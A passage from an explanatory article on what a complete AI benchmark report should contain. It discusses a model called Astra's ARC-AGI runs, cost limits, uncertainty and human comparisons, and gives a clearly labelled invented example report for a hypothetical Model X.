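| Missing results | Scores at all six effort levels with both harnesses | – |

The question about payment arises because ARC Prize's policy limits each run to $10,000. All twelve Astra runs cost more than that at list prices, and the policy lists no exceptions. OpenAI may have supplied free computing, which the policy allows, and the real cost to the foundation would then be much lower. A complete form would include a line showing how the runs were paid for.

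The missing standard error matters less here than it would for a score in the middle of the scale. If each game were either passed or failed and Astra had passed all 55, the Wilson interval would run from about 93% to 100%. RHAE gives partial credit, so this interval is only a rough guide. The other five Provider Adapter runs scored almost as high, which suggests that a second run at high effort would also score near the top.

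The most important missing information is in the human comparison. ARC Prize has published enough to show that Astra usually needed fewer moves than the median player who finished. To work out what share of all players it beat on the semi-private games, readers would also need the results of the people who failed.

### The full claim about Model X

With invented details for the fields that the headline left out, a full report of Model X's 85% could read:

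> On 3 November 2026, Model X (version 2.1, the version on sale) solved 102 of the 120 semi-private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, or 85%, with a standard error of 3.3 points and a 95% interval from 79% to 91%. It ran once at medium reasoning effort, in the tester's public harness and without tools, and had one attempt at each puzzle. A puzzle counted as solved only if every cell of every answer grid was right. The run cost $240 at list prices. The developer had trained the model on the public training puzzles but not on the public evaluation puzzles, where it scored 87%. Separately, 400 paid members of the public each tried about 25 of the semi-private puzzles in 90 minutes, also with one attempt at each, and earned a bonus for every puzzle they solved. They saw the puzzles as pictures, while the model received them as numbers. Their median score was 68%, and 78% of them scored below 85%. An outside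 organisation ran both tests and chose the settings, and the developer paid for the computing. Model X scored 79% at low effort and 88% at high effort. The tester could not complete a run at maximum effort because of time-outs.
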